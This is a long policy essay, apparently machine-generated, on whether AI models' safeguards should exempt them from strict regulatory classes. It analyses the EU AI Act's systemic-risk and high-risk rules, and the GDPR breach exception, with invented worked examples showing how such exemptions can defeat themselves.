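# Whether an AI model's safeguards should exempt it from the rules that require them

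## How an exemption for safeguards can defeat itself

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence often sort AI models into classes and give each class different duties. The European Union's 2024 AI Act does this for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. It classifies the most capable of them as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A company that offers such a model in Europe must evaluate it, report serious incidents, guard it against theft and reduce the dangers it poses. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties.

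A model's designation is the legal class that determines which duties apply to it. Some of these duties require safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm. A provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) might install filters that block dangerous answers, limit who may use certain functions, or protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines risk mitigation in much the same way, and excludes steps such as passing a risk on to someone else or accepting it.

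Other duties concern oversight. They require the provider to notify a regulator, test the model, keep records, report incidents or let outsiders check its work. These duties produce evidence, which can make the model less dangerous only indirectly. For example, an incident report may help prevent a later incident, but not the one it describes.

If a model can leave the strict class because its safeguards make it low-risk, the provider may lose its only reason to keep those safeguards. There is still a respectable case for letting the model out. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains the Act's tiers partly by the principle of proportionality, under which lesser risks attract lighter rules. If a filter has turned a large risk into a small one, lighter rules seem to follow.

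### Risk before and after safeguards

Rules for swimming pools can illustrate the problem. Suppose a town designates any pool deeper than one metre a "hazardous pool", so that depth triggers the designation. The owner must then put a locked fence around the pool, which is a safeguard. The owner must also register the pool with the council and admit an inspector once a year, which are oversight duties. A deep pool next to a school is dangerous without its fence and fairly safe with it. If the council released every pool that had become fairly safe from these requirements, the owner of a fenced pool could obtain a release and then take down the fence.

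Risk managers call the two levels of danger inherent risk and residual risk. CIPFA, the British accountancy body for the public sector, defines inherent risk as the risk an activity would pose with no controls in place, and residual risk as what remains after controls. NIST's *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the first term in nearly the same way, as the risk in the absence of deliberate action by management to change its severity. However, *Inherently Confusing*, a note from the safety consultancy Risktec, points out that some practitioners include existing controls in inherent risk, and that several major safety standards use neither term. Engineers in the nuclear industry prefer "unmitigated". "Risk before safeguards" is plainer and makes clear which level it means, which matters here because the whole argument depends on the difference.

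For AI models, the closest equivalent to the depth of the pool is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) restate the AI Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten million billion billion operations) has the capabilities that put it in the strict class, unless its provider can show otherwise. Compute is easy to measure, and a company can forecast it before training starts. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Depth is likewise a very imperfect proxy for the risk of drowning.

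Koessler and colleagues compare three things that a threshold could measure. They would use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and capabilities, meaning what a model can do, as the main trigger for extra safety measures. They consider risk, the likelihood and severity of harm, the ideal trigger, but think estimates of it are too unreliable to decide matters alone. Their purposes do not require them to ask whether a provider can change the measured quantity by adding a safeguard. An output filter changes residual risk, as intended, but it does not change training compute and does not obviously change what the underlying model can do.

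### The argument in steps

1. A model falls into a regulated class, and the designation obliges its provider to adopt safeguards.
2. The provider adopts them, and they lower the model's residual risk.
3. The law releases from the class any model with low residual risk, so the designation ends.
4. The duty to keep the safeguards came from the designation, so that duty ends too.

The provider may then lawfully switch the safeguards off. If it does, the risk returns to its old level and the reason for the exemption is gone.

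Step 3 causes the problem. Using residual risk for other purposes is harmless and very common. In the ordinary risk management process that Koessler and colleagues describe, a company estimates the risk of an activity and compares it with a limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and repeats the exercise until it may go ahead. The company uses the comparison to judge whether it has done enough, and meeting the limit does not release it from the measures that brought the estimate down. Teichmann finds the same arrangement in Article 9(5) of the AI Act, which covers AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Providers of these "high-risk" systems must bring residual risk down to an acceptable level to comply, but their systems remain in the high-risk class and subject to its rules.

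The reasoning becomes circular only when the same low figure also decides whether the rules apply at all. The European Commission has ruled this out for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the idea persists in policy texts. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, as Koessler and colleagues report, ministers undertook to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", which is a test of risk before safeguards. Sixteen companies made parallel commitments at the same summit, but theirs allow a company to take several factors into account when defining its thresholds, including "implemented safeguards". This flexibility does little harm when a company is making its own decision about whether to proceed, but a legislature that used it to define which models a law covers would be putting step 3 into law.

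### A worked example

In an invented example with arbitrary units, a model poses a risk of 100 before safeguards. The regulated class contains every model whose risk is above 40. Providers in the class must adopt safeguards that cut risk by 80%, which brings this model down to 20.

If the law compares the threshold with residual risk, and the provider does only what the law requires of it, events run as follows.

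| Assessment | Risk on the day | In the class? | What the provider then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Yes | Adopts the safeguards, as it must |
| Second | 20 | No | Drops the safeguards, as it may |
| Third | 100 | Yes | Adopts them again |
| Fourth | 20 | No | Drops them again |

A result is stable if neither the regulator nor the provider has a reason to change anything. If the provider runs safeguards only when required to, no result is stable. If the model is in the class, the provider runs the safeguards, so the risk is 20 and the model should be out. If the model is out of the class, the provider drops the safeguards, so the risk is 100 and the model should be in. A stable result is possible only if the provider keeps the safeguards without a duty to do so, because the risk then stays at 20 and the model stays out of the class. In that case, public safety depends on the provider's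 choice, and the requirement to adopt safeguards binds nobody.

In the example, where safeguards remove 80% of the risk, the circle affects every model whose risk before safeguards is above 40 and no higher than 200, since an 80% cut brings 200 down to exactly 40. A model that starts at 250 comes down to 50, so it stays in the class and keeps its duties. The law therefore stops requiring safeguards only for the models whose risk they reduce enough. A stricter requirement makes this worse. If the law had required safeguards that cut risk by only half, the model in the table would have come down to 50 and remained under the duty, but the 80% requirement exempts it.

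A law that compares the threshold with risk before safeguards avoids this problem. The model's risk before safeguards is 100 whatever the provider installs, which is above the threshold of 40, so the model is in the regulated class. The provider runs the safeguards, and the public faces a risk of 20. The next assessment gives the same result.

This stability has drawbacks. A provider with superb safeguards is in the same class as one with barely adequate safeguards, so the designation itself gives neither a reason to exceed the minimum. Somebody also has to estimate how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. A legislature can avoid this by using a proxy such as training compute, which safeguards don't affect, but the rule will then cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. I don't think any version of the rule is stable, precise and favorable to good safeguards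 all at once; at least, neither of the two simple versions here is.

An obvious objection to the table is that no sensible provider would behave like that. A company that has just left the class would see that dropping its safeguards would put it back in, with the registration, testing and paperwork that membership brings, so it would keep them. The prospect of designation would then keep the safeguards in place, as the duty did before.

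The threat of designation sometimes keeps the safeguards in place, depending on how quickly the regulator would learn that they had gone. Suppose the safeguards cost the provider 5 a month to run and the oversight duties cost 3 a month while the model is in the class (invented figures again). The provider drops the safeguards, the regulator notices after one month, and the model spends six months back in the class before the next assessment releases it. The provider has saved 5 and paid 18, so it would have done better to keep the safeguards. But if the regulator takes a year to notice, the provider has saved 60 and paid the same 18. It has also broken no rule, because the rules didn't apply to the model while it was outside the class. Regulators learn that safeguards have gone mainly through notifications, test results and inspections, and the exemption may have ended those as well.

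### The second loop: evidence

Before a regulator can exempt a model because its safeguards work, someone has to show that they do. In older industries, this often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, starts from the premise that designers can never remove every risk. For safety-critical systems, the developer has to document what it did about the remaining risks, and a "risk owner" then decides whether to accept them or spend more on reducing them. Any credible figure for residual risk therefore depends on a great deal of testing and record-keeping.

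Many providers have to do the testing and keep the records only because of designation. An exemption that ends the designation also ends these duties, so once it is granted, the regulator can no longer count on receiving proof that the safeguards work. Safeguards that worked when the exemption was granted can later fail, because users find new wordings that get past a filter, and the provider changes the model, connects it to new tools or sells it to new customers. Ziosi and colleagues describe safeguards like these, which are placed around a model in the finished product, as brittle and as offering little assurance.

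In the worked example, the regulator exempted the model because its safeguards removed 80% of the risk. The break-even point is 60%, which leaves a residual risk of 40. If attackers' discoveries bring the true figure down to 55%, the residual risk rises to 45 and the model belongs in the class again, but nobody is required to run the test that would reveal this. The provider has acted in good faith and may still believe that its filters work as well as they did when they were assessed. The loop about evidence can therefore cause problems even where the loop about safeguards does not, because it can happen without anyone switching a safeguard off.

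The evidence available at the time of the application is also a problem, because a model exempted at launch has no record of use. The regulator must rely on tests from before release, which the provider will usually have designed and run. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds for deciding whether a company may go ahead with a project can encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. The temptation must be stronger when an estimate of 39 instead of 41 also frees the company from a whole body of law. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more broadly that companies learn to design around regulatory categories, for instance by splitting or rebranding a high-risk system, without reducing harm much. Its argument is based on how complex systems behave and includes no count of cases, but a class boundary that depends on the provider's own measurements seems especially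 easy to design around.

### When the argument fails

Some exemptions for safeguards are coherent. The argument that an exemption defeats itself applies only if the exemption removes the duty to keep the safeguard it was granted for, and many laws do not work that way.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has a good example, and the United Kingdom has kept a version of the law. If a company loses control of personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must tell them without undue delay. Article 34, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, makes an exception in paragraph 3(a) if the company had applied protective measures to the data, in particular measures that make the data unintelligible to anyone without authorisation, "such as encryption". Suppose an employee leaves a laptop full of medical records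 on a train. If the records are properly encrypted and the key is safe, whoever picks up the laptop can't read them, and the company may not have to notify the patients.

A company earns this exemption from Article 34 by having a safeguard in place, and the exemption does not undermine that safeguard because it removes only the duty to inform people. Article 32 still requires companies to protect data to a level appropriate to the risk, whether or not a breach has happened or anyone has been notified. It lists encryption among the measures to use where appropriate, so a company could in principle comply some other way. But if a company decrypted its patient records because Article 34 had once excused it from notifying people, that earlier exemption would not help it comply with Article 32.

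The exception also applies to each breach separately, and covers only measures that the company had applied to the data affected by that breach. A company that stops encrypting its data in March cannot rely on its earlier encryption when a breach happens in June. It has to qualify again at every breach, whereas a model that leaves a regulated class stays out until somebody puts it back.

Much of the evidence also remains. Article 32 requires, again where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the security measures work. Under Article 33(5), the company must document every breach, including its effects and the company's response, in enough detail for the regulator to verify compliance. Under Article 34(4), the regulator can order the company to inform people after all.

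The arrangement is weaker when it comes to notifying the regulator. Article 33(1) already excuses a company from reporting a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, which is sometimes the case when the data was well encrypted. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position under which companies would report a breach to the regulator only if it is likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. If the proposal became law, a company whose encryption brought a breach below high risk would not have to notify either the people affected or the regulator. The duty of security would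 remain, so the GDPR would still avoid the loop about safeguards. But it could move partway into the loop about evidence, because the regulator would hear of fewer breaches that tested a company's security and would depend more on the company's own records.

The argument is also weaker when the provider cannot easily remove the safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues sort mitigations by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider environment. An output filter is part of the system, and an engineer can switch it off in an afternoon. A provider that kept hazardous material out of the training data would have to train the model further to undo that. Giving credit for filtering the training data is therefore safer, because its effect will probably remain after the duty ends. Further training could still reverse it, so the regulator would want to know how much that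 would cost and who would notice.

Finally, another legal duty may still require the safeguard after the designation is removed. Teichmann discusses two EU cybersecurity laws that apply alongside the AI Act: NIS2, for essential and important services, and DORA, for finance. If one of them obliged a bank to protect the AI model it runs, the bank would still have that duty after the model was released from a class under the AI Act. But the other law has to cover the same safeguard that earned the release. A cybersecurity law may well require a company to guard a model's weights without requiring the model to refuse questions about nerve agents. Where no other law requires the safeguard, the regulator can make it a binding condition that stays enforceable after the lighter designation is granted, as US air pollution law does for factories that accept limits on their emissions.

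### Whether providers would keep their safeguards anyway

The best reply to this argument is that its logic is sound but doesn't matter in practice, because companies have their own reasons to run safeguards. A chatbot that helps a poisoner causes a scandal, business customers ask about security before they sign, and a court may award damages to the victims. By the time an exemption arrives, the provider has also already spent much of the money, on building filters and training staff. On this view, unlike the company in the table above, real companies would keep their safeguards, and the exemption would spare them only the paperwork.

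I think this is right about some safeguards and some companies. But the argument saves the exemption only if it holds for the particular safeguards that earned the exemption, at the strength that earned it. A company's interest in avoiding embarrassment might support filters that remove half of the risk in the worked example, which leaves 50, above the law's limit of 40. The missing safeguards are likely to be the ones that protect strangers, because the company bears little of the harm to them. They are also likely to be the ones that annoy paying customers, because strict filters block legitimate questions along with dangerous ones.

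The reply also has to hold under competition. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that the leading AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Several companies have since published fuller policies, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines. Microsoft's policy pairs indicators of risk with controls meant to bring residual risk to an acceptable level, but the evaluation finds no risk modelling behind this and no demonstration that the controls achieve it. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a filter achieves little if the same answer is freely available elsewhere. But a voluntary commitment with this clause is a weak substitute for a duty,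 because a competitor's release can weaken Microsoft's reason for a safeguard while the harm Microsoft's own model could do stays the same.

Liability would work only if victims could trace the harm to the model and to the missing safeguard, and if the company could pay. Both may be true for ordinary losses. But the disasters that strict classes mostly exist to prevent could cause damage that exceeds everything the company owns. Beyond that point, a larger expected disaster does not increase what the company expects to pay.

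Suppose the reply passed all these tests, and a regulator knew that a company would keep its safeguards at full strength without a duty to do so. That would be a reason to doubt whether the company ever needed the duty, but it would not support an exemption based on residual risk. Such an exemption does not distinguish this company from others, because a company that will keep its filters for years and one that will drop them next month both have a residual risk of 20 on the day of the assessment.

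## The EU AI Act: classifying models by capability

The EU's strict class for general-purpose models avoids this problem, at least on the European Commission's reading of the AI Act. A model belongs to the class because of what it can do, and its provider cannot remove it by pointing to its safeguards. But this reading comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, and the Act's wording leaves some room for a different answer.

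### From definitions to duties

The class depends on two definitions, neither of which mentions safeguards. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build products on a model and the customers who use them.

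*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, puts a model in the class automatically if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission may also decide to add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Because capabilities are hard to measure, a model is presumed under Article 51(2) to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

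The Act defines the class by capability, but in practice a provider usually learns that its model is in the class by counting the operations used to train or modify it. The European Commission explains in a footnote to its guidelines that, until it adopts other benchmarks, a provider has to notify it only if a model has met or will meet a compute threshold, whether through training or modification.

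Safeguards cannot lower that count, because operations a provider has already performed stay in it. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, the count includes the computation used to enhance a model's capabilities through pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning.

A provider also cannot present a safer version as a new model. The Commission treats all development by the same provider, from the start of the large pre-training run, as part of a single model's life. If a company spends three months training its model to refuse questions about pathogens, it still has the same model, and that model remains in the same class.

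The criteria in Annex XIII leave more room for an exemption based on safeguards, because some of them concern more than capability. Recital 111 gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. None of these is a safeguard, but a provider can change the tools and the number of users at any time. It could cut a model off from the internet or limit sales to two hundred vetted customers. Both steps can lower risk, and limits on access are safeguards in the ordinary sense. If the Commission had designated a model because of its tools or number of users, these steps might support an argument for lifting the designation.

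Recital 111 also allows future thresholds to take account of how a provider will place a model on the market and how many users it may affect. Under such a threshold, a provider could keep a model out of the class by restricting its launch, then widen the launch later. This would be a milder problem than an exemption for filters, since a regulator can count users more easily than it can tell whether a filter works.

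Article 55 sets out what the provider of a model in the class must do, in addition to the duties for general-purpose models generally.

| Article 55(1) | What the provider must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave | Oversight |
| (b), first part | Assess possible systemic risks at EU level and their sources | Oversight |
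| (b), second part | Mitigate those risks | Safeguard |
| (c) | Track, document and report serious incidents | Oversight |
| (d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | Safeguard |

The general duty to make the model safer takes up only half of point (b). The Commission reads it as continuing throughout the model's life and requiring measures that are effective and proportionate to the risks. The evaluations and incident reports show whether those measures work. All these duties depend on the classification, so removing it would end the duty to make the model safer as well as the duties to evaluate it and report incidents.

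Providers of open-source models would be released from even more duties. The Act exempts them, under certain conditions, from documentation duties that apply to other general-purpose models, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If an open-source model left the systemic-risk class, its provider might therefore also stop owing technical documentation to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

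### How a provider contests the classification

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. In the notification, they give the estimate to two significant figures and explain their method. The model and most of its safeguards may not exist yet when the provider sends the notification.

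With the notification, the provider may submit arguments against the classification. *Article 52* requires the provider to show that its model, although it meets the requirement for the class, "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The European Commission expects many such claims to be about capability. For example, a provider would argue that it trained its model inefficiently, so the model passed 10^25 FLOP but still cannot match the leading models.

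The provider has to prove this. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises it to add anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the tools it is likely to use. The list includes data curation, so a provider that kept hazardous material out of the training data can offer this as evidence of what the model cannot do. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one whose model was trained with twenty times as much.

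Before rejecting a claim, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision and hear its reply. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it rejects the claim, the provider has owed them since the model first met the condition for the class, so a provider that did nothing in the meantime would have been in breach from that point. If it accepts the claim, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision.

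A provider that succeeds must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, or if it learns that such a change is coming. It must do the same if it discovers that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the model separately under Annex XIII.

The provider of a model that the Commission designated under Annex XIII can instead request a reassessment under Article 52(5), six months after the designation at the earliest, and again six months after a refusal. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must base the reassessment on the criteria in Annex XIII. Judging by the examples in Recital 111, adding a filter would probably not affect any of these criteria, whereas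 removing tools or users might. A filter added after the designation would still count as new, and paragraph 47 of the guidelines, which covers reassessment, does not expressly exclude mitigations.

### Why the Commission does not count mitigations

A provider might also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risks. In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the European Commission responds that mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" are "not suitable grounds" for excluding a model from the class, because the model "still poses systemic risks which must continuously be assessed and mitigated". The Commission adds that the provider can use the same mitigations to meet its duties under Article 55(1).

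In the worked example, a model posed a risk of 100 before safeguards and 20 with its filters running. Under paragraph 40, the provider cannot use the lower figure to leave the class, but can use it to show that it has done what Article 55 requires. The provider still has to keep the filters.

The reference to planned mitigations matters because providers notify the Commission so early. A provider that contests its classification before training starts can only describe the filters it plans to use. If the Commission accepted those plans as grounds for exclusion, it would exempt the model from the duty to mitigate risks because the provider had promised to mitigate them.

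The Commission's stated reason is weak because it assumes the point in dispute. A heavily protected model "still poses" systemic risks only if they are measured without counting its safeguards. The structure of the Act gives a better reason for classifying models without counting their safeguards. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of models in the class to mitigate systemic risks. If successful mitigation took a model out of the class, this duty would continue to bind only the providers that had not fully performed it.

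There is still a case for a softer rule, under which the Commission would accept strong filters as grounds for exclusion. It could rely on the existing duty of renewed notification to learn when a provider removes them. In the earlier example, the provider gained by dropping its safeguards only if the regulator was slow to notice. Providers that had to announce the change in advance would gain much less from it, and many would probably keep their filters.

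This would weaken the loop about safeguards but do little about the loop about evidence. A provider can notify again only if it knows that something has changed, and while its model is outside the class, it has no duty under Article 55 to run the adversarial tests that would reveal a new way past its filters. This is less of a problem for claims about capability, because a model seldom becomes more capable unless somebody trains it further or gives it new tools, although Recital 111 recognises that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release.

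The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, has a similar structure. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which must then assess and mitigate systemic risks. User numbers are a crude measure of danger, but good moderation does not reduce them, so platforms of that size have the same status however well they moderate their content.

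### Whether the wording lets safeguards back in

The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A provider could therefore rely on its safeguards despite paragraph 40 and, if the Commission rejected its argument, ask the EU courts to overrule the decision. The text of the Act would give the argument some support.

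Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics" and does not limit these to capabilities. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a safeguard that works makes harm less probable. A provider could therefore argue that safeguards reduce a model's risk as the Act defines it, and that a sufficiently well-protected model presents too little risk to count as systemic.

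The strength of this argument depends on the safeguard. An output filter or an identity check belongs to the service around the model, so it is hard to call it a characteristic of the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, is a harder case because it changes the model's weights. A model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen does differ from one that explains it. The Commission's word "mitigations" is broad enough to cover both kinds of safeguard, but a court could treat them differently. It would then have to consider that further training can undo the refusals, and that the model may still have the knowledge it declines to share.

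The word "exceptionally" is a serious obstacle for the provider. Every provider in the class must mitigate its model's systemic risks. If doing so well were enough to leave the class, every provider that complied fully could use the exception, and it would not be exceptional. The definition of systemic risk also covers reasonably foreseeable harm, and anyone who runs a filter can foresee that some users will get past it.

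Hacker and colleagues argue more broadly that, to be classified, a model must have high-impact capabilities and also exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. They accept that Article 51 seems at first glance to make the capabilities sufficient, but they think the purpose and structure of the rules show otherwise. Without the second requirement, they argue, any model among the most advanced would count as systemically risky, even one that posed no such risk because of, for example, "near-perfect guardrails".

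There is good support for the general point that a model can meet the requirement for the class and still present no systemic risks. Article 52(2) exists for such models, so the legislature must have thought they were possible. The Commission accepts this too, in paragraph 33 of its guidelines. However, Recital 111 states that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so this one makes the argument harder to sustain but does not refute it.

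The example is much weaker than the point it illustrates, because a model exempted from the rules because of its guardrails would no longer be required to keep them. Hacker and colleagues mention guardrails only in parentheses, and their article is mainly about what systemic risk means, so they may not have intended the example to be an important part of their argument.

They may be right that capability is not always enough, but it doesn't follow that guardrails make the difference. A fact about the model that its provider cannot change would be a better basis for an exemption, but it is hard to think of a convincing one. For example, a company that sold a frontier model to only three hospitals might argue that no harm could spread at scale along the value chain. But that argument relies on a limit on access, which is a safeguard the company could remove by taking on new customers next month.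 The Commission's account of the procedure contains no example of a highly capable model that would qualify. This second kind of claim may therefore be almost useless in practice, even if the law allows it.

The word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk also leaves room for argument. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings and conclude that one prevails, although they would prefer another. On this reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. A risk that is about the same in both does not count, however serious it is.

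Someone then has to decide whether to compare the models with or without their safeguards. In a hypothetical case, an older model with no filters might pose a risk of 30, while a frontier model poses 100 without filters and 20 with them. If the regulator compares the models as sold, the frontier model is safer, and its risk is not specific to its capabilities. Without filters, the frontier model is more than three times as dangerous as the older one. To explain risk specific to capabilities, Hacker and colleagues note that an advanced model could give more help to people planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They call this an uplift in capabilities, which suggests a comparison without safeguards and fits poorly with their example of near-perfect guardrails.

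Making these arguments in court would be expensive for a provider. The Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties, so unless a court granted interim relief, the provider would have to keep its guardrails, run its evaluations and report incidents until the case ended, even though it was suing to be freed from those duties.

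The Commission could change the position more easily. It plans to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop, and it showed that it will adjust them when it changed the compute figure for recognising a general-purpose model after the 2025 consultation. It could rewrite paragraph 40, which keeps safeguards out of the classification, without a vote in the European Parliament, so that rule is less secure than the articles it interprets.

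### When newer models overtake an old one

A model might also leave the class regardless of its safeguards, because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, which keep changing. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. Its guidelines confirm that the required level of capability is not fixed.

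Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". An older model can lose its classification because of new models, even though its risks and uses have not changed. They add that if progress stalled, it would be unclear which models counted as the most advanced.

If an old model left the class in this way, its provider could drop the filters that Article 55 had required, as in the worked example. The model could still do everything it could do before, and many customers might still use it despite its rivals' advances.

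Even when newer models are available, an attacker might turn to the old one, which would no longer have its filters. The newer models would be in the class, so their providers would have to protect them, and the attacker might not be able to get past those protections.

It is unclear how often this would happen, because the Act provides no obvious procedure for it. A provider contests the classification when it notifies the Commission, and the Commission compares the model with others at that time. Only models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII can be reassessed after six months. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP also stays above that figure permanently, so the presumption continues to apply.

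A model is more likely to escape classification through a change in the threshold. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If it raised the figure to 10^26, every model between the old and new figures would lose the presumption, though some might still qualify on their actual capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues would solve the problem by separating the definition of systemic risk from the rule for which models must meet the duties in Article 55. The definition would no longer refer to the most advanced models, and the rule would use thresholds such as training compute, benchmark results, release date or provider size. A threshold based on release date would not exempt a model merely because better ones had appeared, since the date never changes. The proposed thresholds also do not depend on how well a provider has protected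 its model, so the reform would rule out the argument about near-perfect guardrails that the current text allows, as Hacker and colleagues read it.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, does not alter the definitions in Article 3(64) and (65), Articles 51, 52 and 55, or Annex XIII. The threshold for the presumption remains 10^25 FLOP, and the amendments give no new support to the view that mitigations should count.

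Another part of the Act, however, does make a legal category depend on safeguards. From 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If the provider did not intend a system for this purpose, the ban on marketing it applies only if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. The ban could therefore apply to one image generator but not to another with the same underlying model, because only the second has good filters.

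A provider needs safeguards to comply with this ban, and complying does not end its duty to have them, so the rule does not defeat itself. However, the ban applies to placing a system on the market or putting it into service, so a provider that weakened its filters a year after launch might argue that it had done neither. The regulation partly addresses this gap by requiring safeguards that also correct misuse when people observe or report it.

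The regulation also gives the AI Office a power that could make an exemption for safeguards workable. When the Office investigates an AI system under its supervision, such as a chatbot from the company that developed the underlying model, the company may offer commitments to ensure compliance. The Office can make these binding and end its proceedings. It can fine the company for breaking them, and can reopen the case if the facts change materially or the company supplied misleading information.

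A company's promise to maintain a filter on those terms would be binding. But the power is for closing investigations into AI systems, not for deciding whether a model belongs in the strict class. When the Commission accepts a provider's arguments under Article 52, the guidelines provide for renewed notification if the facts change, but not for making acceptance conditional on the provider keeping its filters running. As long as the Commission cannot impose such a condition, it has good reason not to count mitigations at all.

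## High-risk AI systems in the EU: why human oversight does not remove the label

The AI Act's other strict class covers AI systems. A system is the finished product people use, such as a program for sorting job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose. Their classification depends mainly on the provider's intended use, so a small, simple system meant to choose which applicants get an interview is high-risk, while a far more capable one meant to recommend music may not be.

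Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge should be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. This oversight should not exempt a system from the high-risk class, because Article 14 applies only to systems in that class. If regulators exempted hiring software because it only advises a recruiter who makes every final decision, Article 14 would stop applying to it, and the provider could then take the recruiter out of the process.

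### What the Commission's draft says about human involvement

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) rejects the argument that human oversight stops a system from being high-risk. According to paragraph 70, classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification". Under paragraph 71, a provider cannot put a system in a low-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

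The Commission gives two reasons why human oversight does not remove the high-risk label, and they are better than the one it gave in paragraph 40 of its 2025 guidelines for refusing to count mitigations. First, a safeguard does not change what the test examines, since software that ranks candidates still ranks them when a recruiter approves the result. Second, Article 14 already requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so having that oversight cannot show that a system is not high-risk.

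A listed system can avoid the high-risk label only by meeting one of four conditions in Article 6(3), and paragraph 88 of the draft rules out any separate assessment of how much risk the system poses. A provider therefore cannot avoid the label by arguing that the class exists to catch significant risks and that its own system, with a careful reviewer, poses none.

### The exemption for minor tasks

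The four conditions describe tasks that typically have no material influence on a decision. The draft illustrates each of them.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership number against an official register |
| (b) Improving the result of a finished human activity | Flagging errors or contradictions in completed work |
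| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for bias |
| (d) A preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim |

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or performance at work.

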